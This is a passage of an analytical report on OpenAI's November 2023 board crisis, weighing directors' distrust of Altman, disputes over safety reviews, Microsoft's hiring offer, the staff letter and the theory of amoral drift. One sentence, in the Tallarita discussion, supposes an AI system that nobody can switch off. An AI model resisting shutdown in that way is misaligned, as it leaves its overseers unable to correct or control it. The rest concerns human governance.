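The directors' later statements match that announcement. Toner told the court there was "no one single cause" but a pattern that involved Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, as Fortune (2026) reported. In testimony covered by The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley described "buckets of concerns": resistance to oversight, lies and worries that senior leaders had raised. She said the board doubted it could trust what Altman told it. She also thought the lying was spreading through the company, and Lopatto (2026) quotes her describing a "culture of lying".

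Murati made a narrower complaint, testifying that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). She called her concerns "completely management related", Field reports, and said she had wanted Altman to lead clearly and not undermine her. The lawsuit was about OpenAI's mission, so it would have been natural for her to mention a fear of catastrophe in her testimony if she had one.

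Candour mattered to the board partly because it could not apply OpenAI's rules on conflicts of interest without knowing which directors had a stake. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, the directors were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund. Altman said he did not benefit from the fund, but Toner complained that he had kept presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in the company.

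These accounts have some weaknesses. Toner and McCauley were defending a decision that had cost them their seats. Murati runs her own AI company, Thinking Machines Lab, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Musk's lawyers chose to present much of this testimony, and in their closing argument they used the dismissal to suggest that even OpenAI's board did not trust Altman, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. Altman also testified. He accused Musk of seeking control of OpenAI, according to Axios, and was cross-examined about what Murati, Sutskever and Toner had said of him.

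Sutskever, by contrast, had financial interests that favoured OpenAI. He said in his deposition that he still had a financial interest in the company, that this interest had grown since he left, and that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees, but he confirmed what he had written about Altman. The most important evidence of distrust also predates the lawsuit. Murati wrote her complaints fourteen months before the dismissal, Sutskever wrote his memo before the vote, and the directors gave the same reason on the day they dismissed Altman.

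### Three separate disputes about safety reviews

Some of the distrust was about safety procedures. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint committee, the deployment safety board, that reviewed models before release. Accounts of the crisis often conflate three incidents involving this committee.

| Incident | Allegation | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| New features for GPT-4, winter 2022 | Altman told the directors that the committee had approved three features. Toner later learned that it had approved one. | Whether Altman misled the directors deliberately or was mistaken |
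| GPT-4 in India | Microsoft tried out the model there without the committee's approval, and Altman did not tell the directors. | How widely Microsoft made it available |
| GPT-4 Turbo, a later version | Altman told Murati that OpenAI's lawyers thought the model did not need to go to the committee. Murati testified that this was false. | Whether the model went through the committee anyway |

The first two come from *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes the Indian episode as a deployment and one of the red flags that led to the dismissal.

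The third rests on Murati's testimony. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports this testimony without naming the model. Sutskever's memo included what appears to be the same incident, and his deposition identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo. He admitted in the deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through the committee, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He had relied on Murati's account and never asked Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion Altman had allegedly misreported.

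At trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo presented a more serious version of the third incident. He asked an expert witness, David Schizer, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo with no safety review and had told others that it needed none. Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour, said that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. He was giving an opinion on Molo's version of events, so his answer is not evidence that a model skipped its review.

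The three allegations are about what Altman told people, or failed to tell them, about safety checks, not about whether a model was dangerous. One of Toner's complaints in her 2024 interview was similar. She said Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so directors could not tell how well the processes were working.

### What the law firm said about safety

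The most official account of the directors' motives comes from the law firm WilmerHale. A special committee of OpenAI's new board hired the firm on 8 December 2023, and two new directors, Bret Taylor and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, oversaw its work. The lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024.

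WilmerHale found that the directors removed Altman because trust between him and them had broken down, and that their statement on 17 November gave their reasons accurately. It also found that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" or the pace of development. If that is right, the board did not act out of panic over a powerful new model, contrary to the popular account.

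WilmerHale's finding is compatible with Toner's account, although OpenAI cited it in May 2024 to rebut her, saying it was disappointed that she kept returning to the subject, as Fortune (2024) reported. Toner had said that the board could not rely on what Altman told it, including about safety procedures, not that a product was unsafe. A director could believe that every model released so far was harmless and still refuse to depend on Altman's reports about the next one. The "loss of trust" that WilmerHale described can begin with a false statement about a safety review.

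There are reasons to be cautious about the review. The summary gives conclusions but not the evidence for them. Zilis, who was represented by Musk's lawyers, told the jury that her greatest concern was the law firm's failure to tell the public what had really happened. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt that Taylor and Summers were independent, but that he had been too far removed to judge the investigation. The board also had an obvious interest in calm, since it published the findings in the same statement that announced Altman's return as a director.

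The lawyers did not clear Altman completely either. They found that the board had acted within its broad discretion in dismissing him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". A board can use its discretion to dismiss a chief executive simply because it no longer trusts him. Conduct mandates removal only if keeping him would be a breach of duty, which is a far higher standard.

WilmerHale also found that the directors thought they were solving an internal management problem and did not expect to destabilise the company. This fits Sutskever's testimony that he had expected employees not to feel strongly either way. If the directors did not expect to ruin OpenAI, they can hardly have decided that a safer world was worth ruining it.

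### The case for fear

There is nonetheless substantial evidence that fear of catastrophe mattered. During the crisis, Fortune relayed a New York Times report that Sutskever thought Altman was bringing technology to market too quickly, without considering the risks. In 2023, according to Karen Hao's reporting in The Atlantic, cited by Fortune (2025), Murati told staff she was not comfortable with Altman leading the company to AGI, and Sutskever said he did not think Altman should have "the finger on the button". In 2026 Sutskever described Altman's conduct as "not conducive to safe AGI", according to Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown*.

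Murati gave a more direct account in a text message to Altman on the night of 19 November. Altman had asked whether it was time to show the directors a letter in which staff threatened to leave. According to Field, Murati replied that it would not matter, because the directors did not care if everyone quit and just did not want his "hand on agi". She was relaying the directors' views in the middle of a negotiation and wanted their decision reversed, so her wording may be unfair to them, but she had just heard their reasons in person.

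All these remarks are about Altman. Nobody in them asks for the research to stop, or to slow down under a different chief executive. The choice of successor also suggests that the directors were not trying to slow the research. On 17 November they promoted Murati, who already ran OpenAI's research, product and safety teams, and announced no change of plan. They chose Shear, who did want AI development to slow down, only after Murati had turned against the decision to remove Altman.

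In his deposition, Sutskever recalled a meeting between the directors and the executives after Altman's dismissal. The executives argued that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not come back, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. As Sutskever remembered it, Toner answered that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission, and she put it more bluntly than that. Asked for his own view, Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that these were definitely not such circumstances.

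Toner's remark to the people who ran OpenAI that the company's survival did not settle the matter is the best evidence for the view that fear makes directors indifferent to commercial loss. It would have alarmed them, and it must have made a compromise harder. But it was consistent with OpenAI's existing doctrine. The company had promised in its Charter to stop competing with a careful rival that was close to AGI, and it had warned investors that they might lose everything. Toner also made the remark after the vote, in reply to a threat, so it is better evidence of how much she was prepared to lose once the company was in danger than of why she had voted to dismiss Altman when she expected a smooth handover.

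The directors also considered merging OpenAI with its rival Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over. According to Sutskever, Toner told the other directors about the proposal on the Saturday or Sunday after the dismissal, but he did not know whether she or Anthropic had made the first contact. On a further call, Anthropic's Dario and Daniela Amodei were excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea. He said the other directors were "a lot more supportive", and he recalled Toner as the most supportive.

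A simpler reading of the proposal to merge with Anthropic is that the directors had lost their chief executive, were losing their interim one, and turned to people who knew the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had been OpenAI's vice-president of research until 2020. But the proposal came from a director who had praised Anthropic in print a month earlier, which raises the suspicion that the board dismissed Altman to move OpenAI's technology to a company they thought safer. Nothing in Sutskever's account places the proposal before the vote, and he had written the case for dismissal himself. If the other directors had wanted a merger all along, they had kept it from him even though they needed his vote.

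A merger would have created a larger AI company under leaders whom some of the directors trusted more, so even on a suspicious reading of their motives, they were not trying to stop AI development. The merger talks are evidence that concern about who controls AGI affected what the directors did after the dismissal, but they are much weaker evidence about why the directors dismissed Altman.

### Quarrels and the balance of the board

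Several of the people involved had personal reasons to want Altman gone. In one section of his memo, Sutskever wrote that Altman had undermined him and set him and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, against each other. In his deposition, Sutskever said Altman had told the two of them conflicting things about how the company would be run, which he regarded as lying. A colleague who felt less wronged might have seen it as indecision or a wish to please everyone.

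Another complaint against Altman in 2023 dated from before the Amodeis left OpenAI in 2020. Dario Amodei had wanted to run all of the company's research and to have Brockman fired. Sutskever thought these demands were unfair, but he faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting them.

In October 2023 Toner published an academic paper that criticised OpenAI and compared it unfavourably with Anthropic. She says Altman then lied to other directors to push her off the board. Sutskever thought it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to have written the paper. He admitted that he had discussed her departure with Altman and had supported it at least at one point, but within weeks he voted with her to remove Altman.

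By Toner's account, the directors were already seriously discussing Altman's dismissal in late October, before the quarrel over the paper. The quarrel may have made them hurry. If Altman had replaced Toner with an ally, the board would have split three to three, and the directors who distrusted him would have lost the power to remove him. They could reasonably see an attempt to replace her as proof of their complaint, because a chief executive who picks his own overseers has no real oversight. But it was also reasonable for Altman to see it as a response to a director who was publicly praising a competitor.

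Personal grievance and principle are hard to separate here. An executive's belief that his boss lies to him is a grievance, but it may also be correct. The four directors who removed Altman gained little from it, which is evidence against a mere power struggle. None of them took his job. It went to Murati, who was not a director and gave it up within days.

### A hurried decision on second-hand evidence

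Sutskever said in 2025 that the board rushed Altman's removal because the directors were inexperienced in board matters. WilmerHale also found that the board acted on a shortened timetable, without giving important partners and staff advance notice, making a full inquiry or letting Altman answer its concerns. Murati testified that the process was neither trustworthy nor transparent, according to Robertson and colleagues, although she had supplied much of the evidence for removing him.

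The inquiry was thin, relying partly on secondhand claims that Sutskever had not checked. In his memo, he wrote that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the start-up investment company he once led, for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this after apparently hearing something similar from Brad Lightcap, an OpenAI executive. Sutskever did not check the claim with Lightcap or speak to several other people whose experiences he described. Asked why, he said it had not occurred to him. He suggested that the directors talk to two senior colleagues, but did not know whether they had. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

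The four votes gave little protection against a mistake that all four directors shared. Murati gave screenshots and stories to Sutskever, who sent his memo to the other three directors. If Murati had misunderstood Altman, all four votes could have been wrong for the same reason. According to Field, Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own. But the outside directors also had some evidence that came from neither of them, including the launch of ChatGPT and Altman's ownership of the Startup Fund, so the votes still provided some check.

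The directors also kept their plan secret because they needed all four of their votes and believed that Altman was good at dividing people. A hearing would have given him days to win one of them over. The directors gave up the chance to test their evidence in order to protect their majority, but they lost that majority anyway when Sutskever changed sides three days after the announcement.

They also depended on Murati and misjudged her. Toner testified that Murati would serve as interim chief executive only if the directors could make the decision look legitimate. Toner thought Murati was best placed to do that herself, by telling staff about her own part in it. Toner said Murati was watching to see which way the wind would blow, and "she didn't realize that she was ..." More experienced directors would probably have secured a public commitment from their chosen successor before acting.

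Poor process explains the surprise and much of the damage, but not why the directors wanted Altman out, since an experienced board with the same doubts might have hired investigators, warned Microsoft and dismissed him a month later. That would also have given it time to check whether its doubts were justified.

### Why honesty mattered so much

McCauley's testimony best connects the directors' concern about AI with their distrust of Altman. She worried that the nonprofit's board was not really overseeing the business at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". The timing also suggests that fear of AI alone was not enough to make the directors act. McCauley had been on the board for five years, while OpenAI built its most powerful models and released ChatGPT. The directors who worried about AI had many reasons to do so in that time, but they moved against Altman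 only when two of his senior colleagues told them that he was untruthful.

The directors might have removed Altman because they distrusted him, even if they had not feared AI. Directors of a bank or a hospital dismiss chief executives who mislead them. Schizer told the jury that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is among a nonprofit board's most important duties, and that it may dismiss one who is not advancing the mission. But directors of ordinary companies can check much of what they hear against audited accounts and sales figures. Toner testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear-cut test for safety, and that OpenAI's safety committee had been slapdash, though less so over time. With so little to measure, the directors had to rely on what the people doing the work told them.

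When the stakes are this high, even a small doubt about the chief executive's word matters a great deal. Suppose a test reveals that a new model has a one in ten thousand chance of causing extinction. On the earlier valuation of human life, releasing it would have an expected cost of $8 trillion. If a director thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the chief executive would hide the result, that doubt has an expected cost of $80 billion, about as much as OpenAI was worth. No director is known to have made this calculation, but it shows why a director who takes extinction seriously might not tolerate a degree of evasiveness that an ordinary board would accept from a successful founder.

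Fear of catastrophe therefore probably contributed to the dismissal by making Altman's honesty matter more. There is little sign that it did so by convincing the directors that OpenAI had to stop or slow down, as the critics claimed.

How much weight each director gave to safety is still uncertain, and the published summary of WilmerHale's review is too short to resolve the question. D'Angelo's motives are the hardest to determine. He had no known ties to effective altruism, and he was probably the one who asked for the screenshots. Yet he was the only one of the four still on the board in March 2024, when Taylor announced that the board had unanimously concluded that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders for OpenAI. D'Angelo may have come to trust Altman again or decided that the company could not do without him.

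## Why the directors lost, and the claim that commercial interests win

Only OpenAI's directors could reinstate Altman or choose new directors. Microsoft, the investors and the staff had no vote, so they had to persuade the people who had dismissed him to bring him back, which took five days.

### Microsoft offers to hire everyone

The directors told Murati of their decision on the night of Thursday 16 November, and Altman at noon on Friday. GeekWire, which examined more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit, reports that Murati warned Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard. Fortune had reported a minute's notice, but even 10 to 15 minutes gave Microsoft too little time to object. By Friday night Brockman, Pachocki and several other researchers had resigned. Scott told colleagues that a "whole horde" of employees had promised to follow Altman and Brockman.

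By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had drawn up the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., which they could file on Monday morning. Microsoft estimated that taking on OpenAI's team would cost about $25 billion, nearly twice what it had committed to OpenAI. On Sunday night, after the directors had appointed Shear, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft.

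Other companies were recruiting too. Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, offered to match OpenAI researchers' salaries, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). But Salesforce could not offer them the chance to carry on the same work. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to use and sell its technology, Nadella testified, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026). If the staff joined as well, Microsoft would have nearly everything it needed to continue OpenAI's research under its own management.

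Nadella said in a deposition that hiring them was "definitely not my preferred thing", and that the worst outcome would have been for them to join Microsoft's competitors. His reluctance is believable because hiring them would have been expensive, so the offer served him best if nobody had to accept it.

It also weakened the directors' reason for holding out. Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the mission, according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership With OpenAI*. Letting OpenAI collapse could hardly serve that mission if the research continued at Microsoft, where the nonprofit's directors would have no say.

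The directors' legal power was also narrower than it looked. According to an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, which GeekWire describes, any merger, dissolution or change of structure needed the approval of limited partners who had contributed most of the money. Microsoft had contributed 85 percent. If those terms still applied in 2023, the directors could dismiss the chief executive on their own but needed Microsoft's consent to merge with Anthropic or close the company.

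### What the staff letter measured

The staff letter appeared on Monday 20 November, with about 500 signatures. More than 700 people had signed by the afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*, and 747 of the 770 employees had signed by the end of the day, according to The Irish Times. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* includes the full text. The signatories demanded that all the directors resign after appointing two new independent directors, and that Altman and Brockman return. They wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft, which had assured them that it had jobs for everyone, and that they would do so "imminently" if the directors refused.

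Some of the 97 percent who signed did so for reasons other than support for Altman. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury in 2026 that she had signed only because she feared that staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft. She trusted Microsoft even less on safety, according to a trial report carried by Sarkari Forms, and thought Altman's return was the best way to stop OpenAI from disintegrating.

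Campbell is one witness, called by Musk's lawyers, and she was describing a decision she had made more than two years earlier. Her account is still plausible, because she did not present the outcome as a success. According to Piedmont Exedra, she testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. An employee could therefore sign despite preferring the old board and distrusting Altman.

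Early signatures also encouraged later ones, because once 500 colleagues had threatened to leave, anyone who wanted OpenAI to survive had a reason to sign, whatever they thought of Altman. In the interview discussed in *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks*, Toner said that staff were told the only options were Altman with a new board or the destruction of the company, and that people were afraid to oppose him because he had a history of retaliation. That is the view of a director whom the letter helped to remove, but staff did know that colleagues would see who had signed.

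According to The Irish Times, the directors were prepared on Monday to test the employees' threat to leave, but they settled before anyone had to choose, so it is unknown how many would have left.

### The pending share sale

Employees also had money at stake, because Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, was leading a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* (Clark, Holmes and Victor) reported that the deal was in its final stages but had not closed. The buyers had not yet sent the money, and Fortune (2023) judged the sale "as good as dead" unless Altman returned. *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* (Heeter and Clark) reported that the sale was back on track once he did. The investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, and perhaps more. Spread evenly across 770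 employees, $1 billion comes to about $1.3 million each, although employees did not hold equal stakes and other investors could sell too.

Moving to Microsoft might not have replaced this money. GeekWire describes the $25 billion estimate as covering pay and unvested equity (shares promised to employees but not yet earned). Employees would have kept the shares they already owned, but in a company with hardly any staff. Altman's return was therefore the best financial outcome for most employees.

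This does not prove that money decided the matter. People could have signed for Campbell's reason, for financial reasons or out of loyalty to Altman. Sutskever also signed, and his shares were worth billions of dollars. But he had the same shares at stake when he voted for the dismissal, so money cannot easily explain why he changed his mind. He told the jury that he reversed himself because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and called the reversal "a Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt.

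### A one-sentence explanation

The directors could have given staff a reason to doubt Altman, but they hardly tried. According to The American Bazaar, Nadella testified that Microsoft first wanted to know whether there had been fraud, a security problem or misconduct, and that the board never gave it a clear explanation. In their letter, staff complained that the directors had "never provided any written evidence" despite many requests.

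The directors had evidence in Sutskever's memo but did not release it to staff. Sutskever and Murati, his main source, both signed the letter complaining that staff had seen no evidence. Releasing the memo would have exposed Murati's part in the dismissal, and its secondhand claims might not have survived scrutiny. Without it, staff heard mostly from Altman's side. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say, "There's been an evil coup."

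The outside directors were also in a poor position to predict the reaction. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever said he had dealt with Toner and McCauley infrequently in 2023, and that he did not think Toner had attended every board meeting in person. Nadella called the episode "amateur city" and said he had wanted to help the board regain control of its employees.

The directors faced a rich partner and staff with valuable shares, but they also had no public case against Altman, and his successor did not support them. These last two problems are a rival to commercial interests as an explanation of the outcome.

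### The terms of the settlement

After Sutskever changed sides, the three outside directors still held out. They had bargaining power because staff and investors needed their votes to bring Altman back and to appoint their successors. Venture capitalists were exploring legal action to force the directors to give in, according to The Irish Times, but these investors had invested on terms that put the mission first.

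On Tuesday 21 November, Altman discussed possible directors by text message with Nadella, Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. According to GeekWire's *Strong, strong no*, Scott firmly opposed Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business. Nadella objected to both Greene and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because they had ties to Microsoft's competitors. Neither joined the board. GeekWire reported Nadella's testimony that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. The American Bazaar reports that Microsoft suggested 13 or 14 candidates, none of whom got a seat at first.

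The final proposal was a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with Altman as chief executive but not a director, and an investigation into his dismissal. Smith thought it "too risky" to leave Altman's future to Summers, whom he considered mercurial. Altman accepted anyway because he wanted to save the company.

The directors lost the main dispute but won some concessions. The signatories had demanded that every director resign, but D'Angelo stayed. Altman returned without his board seat and had to accept an outside inquiry, which later cleared the way for his return to the board. The directors must have had some power to obtain these terms. But Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and Fortune (2023) reported that the new directors, Taylor and Summers, were widely seen as friendlier to investors.

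### Amoral drift

The view that people responsible for protecting a company's mission eventually give way to commercial pressure has roots older than today's AI companies. In 2017 the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described amoral drift, in which a company gradually loses its social commitments. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains that they were writing about publicly traded companies, where the pressure came from the threat of a takeover.

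Their argument starts from shareholders who do care about other people. Suppose a company has 100 million shares worth $100 each, and a bidder offers $110 because it plans to raise profits by polluting. The shareholders together would gain $1 billion, and the pollution would do $5 billion of damage to others. A shareholder sells if

g > q × w × D

where g is the shareholder's gain, q is the probability that this shareholder's decision settles the outcome, w is the weight the shareholder gives to other people's losses, and D is the damage. A sole owner who cares half as much about other people's losses as about her own would refuse the bid. Her decision is certain to settle the matter, and the damage weighs on her like a loss of $2.5 billion.

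Now suppose that 100 million people with the same values own one share each. Each gains $10 by selling. If the chance that a single share decides the outcome is one in a billion, each counts the damage as a loss of only $2.50. So they all sell, and the polluter gets the company, even though each of them would have refused to sell as its sole owner.

Directors can foresee this, so to keep control they adopt the more profitable and more harmful policy themselves before a bidder appears. Hart and Zingales add that many directors wrongly believe the law requires them to maximise shareholder value, so this drift can happen even without the threat of a takeover. They suggest defences that take power away from ordinary shareholders, including special clauses in the company's founding documents, shares with unequal voting rights, and boards like those of charitable foundations.

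OpenAI had a very strong version of the last defence. No bidder could have bought its board, because no shareholder elected it.

### Superstakeholders and a takeover by hiring

The Harvard Law Review chapter explains how the drift could happen anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic protected their boards from shareholders but not from superstakeholders, the employees and technology suppliers to whom they had given large stakes in future profits.

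Paying people in shares changes how much risk they want the company to take. Employees on a fixed salary tend to prefer a stable employer, because they could lose their jobs if the company fails and would gain little if it does very well. Employees with shares gain more from success. Most start-up employees would still worry about being laid off, but OpenAI's researchers could expect to find new jobs quickly. Their shares had also risen steeply in value. The sale to Thrive, which closed in February 2024, valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

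The chapter applies this to November 2023, explicitly as speculation. On its reading, the company had already drifted towards profit, and the board found out how weak it was only when it tried to assert itself. Employees' financial interests are well documented, but the chapter gives no direct evidence that those interests motivated them. Campbell's testimony shows that at least one signatory was thinking about safety.

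*AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (Tallarita, 2023) makes the point that if Microsoft had hired Altman and his team, it would have amounted to "buying" OpenAI without paying its shareholders. Matteo Gatti highlights this point in his review for the online law journal Jotwell. The hiring would have allowed the kind of takeover that OpenAI's structure had ruled out. An ordinary bidder would have had to pay for a company valued at $86 billion and could not have forced the nonprofit to sell. Microsoft needed only the employees' consent and expected to get the team for $25 billion, less than a third of that valuation.

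According to Gatti, Tallarita thinks the problem arises whenever a company accepts strict limits but its people and knowledge can move somewhere without them. Better drafting would help only a little. The people who designed OpenAI's structure had no strong reason to close every loophole, and a company that did so would raise less money than rivals that left investors some hope of profit.

Tallarita would rather try to combine profit with safety than suppress the profit motive. He wants AI companies to choose directors whose viewpoints are more varied, and further from management's way of thinking, than those of directors at ordinary companies. He also wants boards to reward directors for putting in time and debating openly. OpenAI's outside directors had plenty of distance from management, but probably too little contact with the staff.

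Tallarita warns that company law is of little use in a catastrophe. It deals with unforeseen events by giving someone the final say over the company's assets, which doesn't help if the asset is an AI system that nobody can switch off. He therefore wants governments to impose controls like those on nuclear or biological hazards. Toner and McCauley also concluded that self-governance "will not suffice", according to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*, though they had an interest in blaming the structure more than their own handling of the crisis.

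The Harvard Law Review chapter considers whether different pay could prevent the drift. A company could give employees more shares if it met safety goals, but someone would have to measure safety, and shares that vest in three years would do little to restrain a researcher whose work might prove dangerous in twenty. The company could instead pay staff in cash and borrow money on terms that penalised it for abandoning its mission. But AI companies need billions, and few investors would lend on those terms.

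### DeepMind's attempt at independence

DeepMind's founders tried to negotiate some of the independence that OpenAI's board already had. Google had bought the London laboratory in 2014, and the Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's managers had spent years asking for a separate legal structure. They had considered one used by nonprofits, because they thought no single company should control such powerful technology. Google ended the talks, and Hassabis told staff that spring that the effort was over. An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the laboratory's work.

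DeepMind's failed attempt to gain independence from Google is a clearer example of commercial interests winning than OpenAI's crisis. Google owned DeepMind, so the founders could not make it independent without Google's agreement. The public learned of the dispute only after it had ended, and DeepMind kept working under the same leader.

The comparison suggests that directors are most likely to destabilise a company when they have enough legal power to start a conflict but too little practical power to win it. DeepMind's founders lacked the legal power. If OpenAI's staff had had nowhere else to continue their work, the directors' decision would probably have stood, even if it was unpopular and badly explained, and the company would have changed its chief executive once instead of several times in five days.

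### Two theories, the same five days

Both theories can account for everything that happened:

| Event | If concerned directors are too weak | If concerned directors are too dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| The board dismisses Altman without consulting Microsoft | A late reaction by directors who had already lost control of the business | Directors whom investors could not remove took a reckless step |
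| 747 employees threaten to leave | People with shares and job offers overrule the board | The board put an $86 billion company at risk |
| Altman returns and three directors go | Commercial interests win | The board harmed its own mission as well as its investors |

The theories differ less than the table suggests. The theory that directors are too weak is mainly about how disputes end, while the theory that they are too dangerous is mainly about what happens in the meantime. Both can be true, because investors can lose money in a fight that the directors eventually lose. The theories still disagree about how often directors will start such fights and whether their decisions will last.

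The record before November 2023 favours the view that the directors were weak, since the board took no action against Altman for a year after the surprise launch of ChatGPT. But newspapers report boardroom crises and rarely report quiet concessions, so nobody outside the company can count how often the directors gave way.

The best evidence against amoral drift would be a costly decision that lasted. If directors who feared catastrophe held back a valuable product, and the decision still stood a year later even though staff and partners were free to leave, that would show that commercial interests do not always win. If directors repeatedly backed down, but only after fights that lost investors a lot of money, that would support the view that such directors are dangerous even when they lose.

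Neither observation would settle why OpenAI's directors lost. That would take a comparison with a board that faced the same commercial pressure but had a committed successor, checked evidence and an explanation ready for staff and partners on the first day. If the staff still threatened to leave and the board still gave way, commercial power would be the better explanation. If the board's decision held, the directors' mistakes in November 2023 would look decisive.

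## Departures and rival companies founded over safety

OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in November 2023 because they wanted their chief executive back. Others have left AI companies because they thought the companies were dangerous, and some have started competitors. These departures were slower and smaller than that threatened walkout, and the motives are often less clear than later accounts suggest. A founder who leaves a company to compete with it gains customers and recruits by saying they left on principle.

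### Musk's dispute over control

Musk was OpenAI's main financial supporter in its first years. By the summer of 2017 he and the other founders agreed that they needed a for-profit company to pay for computing power, but could not agree on who would run it. In emails and messages that OpenAI (2024) published, Musk asked for a majority of the shares and wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". He also wanted to be chief executive.

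Sutskever and Brockman objected on 20 September 2017 that Musk's terms would give him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", whereas OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". Musk answered that he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying. In January 2018 he told them that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", and he left the board the next month.

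When Elon Musk left OpenAI, it said publicly that Tesla, his car company, was becoming more focused on AI and that his departure would remove a future conflict of interest. It added that he would continue to donate. Eight years later, Musk told jurors that OpenAI had started as a nonprofit because he was worried about AI's dangers and about control by companies like Google, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. Altman testified that Musk had wanted "total control" and had left because he lost confidence in OpenAI, according to Gold and Delouya's *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI*.

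The emails fit Altman's version better, although OpenAI chose which ones to publish while Musk was suing it. The trial did not settle the matter, because the jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits of his complaint (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Fear of AI did play a part in the quarrel. The clearest evidence is that Sutskever and Brockman, who stayed, turned down their richest backer partly because they feared what one person could do with AGI.

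OpenAI lost its largest source of money when Musk left, and a year later it created its capped-profit arm. It would probably have needed outside investors anyway, since the founders already expected to need billions before he left. Altman testified that morale rose after Musk's departure because Musk had demotivated important researchers by ranking their accomplishments. The more lasting harm to OpenAI was competition from xAI, which Musk founded in 2023.

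### The group that founded Anthropic

Dario Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020 with several colleagues. OpenAI (2020) announced that the group was planning a project that would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". Altman wished them well, Amodei told his coworkers that they all shared the goal of safe AGI, and nobody mentioned a dispute over safety.

Vox reported in 2023 that Anthropic's founders said they had left OpenAI to build a safety-first company from the ground up. That explanation later became useful in marketing. A Wall Street Journal reconstruction of the split, based on interviews with people at both companies and republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, describes an internal strategy of presenting Anthropic as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals.

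The same reconstruction attributes the split to years of quarrels over power and credit. In 2017 Amodei was horrified when Musk's demand for a list of each employee's contributions led to the firing of 10 to 20 percent of OpenAI's staff. The next year he agreed to stay if Altman kept Brockman and Sutskever from taking charge, then learned that Altman had told them they could fire him. Amodei kept Brockman off the project that produced OpenAI's first large language models. He was angry that Altman and Brockman had left him out of a meeting with Barack Obama. When Altman came to his house in late 2020 to ask him to stay, Amodei said he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman.

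Some of the disputes were about safety. Amodei had considered quitting after Brockman suggested selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, which would have included Russia and China. In his last weeks at OpenAI, he wrote a memo that contrasted companies that sell products with companies that research AI's dangers and opportunities for the public good. He thought the ideal mix was 75 percent public good and 25 percent market. This is good evidence that he had a principled aim before Anthropic had a brand to protect.

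Amodei no longer treats the disagreement about safety as a sufficient reason for leaving OpenAI. In Bloomberg Originals' *The Real Reason Anthropic's CEO Walked Away From Sam Altman* (2026), he said that such disagreements were valid and common, but that "alone is not sufficient to leave". He said he left because he could not trust OpenAI's leaders to be honest about their values. He was talking about a competitor a few months before Anthropic's stock market listing, so he had reason to be harsh. Still, his account resembles the one OpenAI's directors gave for dismissing Altman in 2023, in that people worried about AI put up with a good deal until they stopped believing a colleague.

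Not everyone who shared the worry left. In *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, an online discussion from the time, participants listed the departures and wondered whether Jan Leike, another safety researcher, would leave too. Leike stayed for more than three years.

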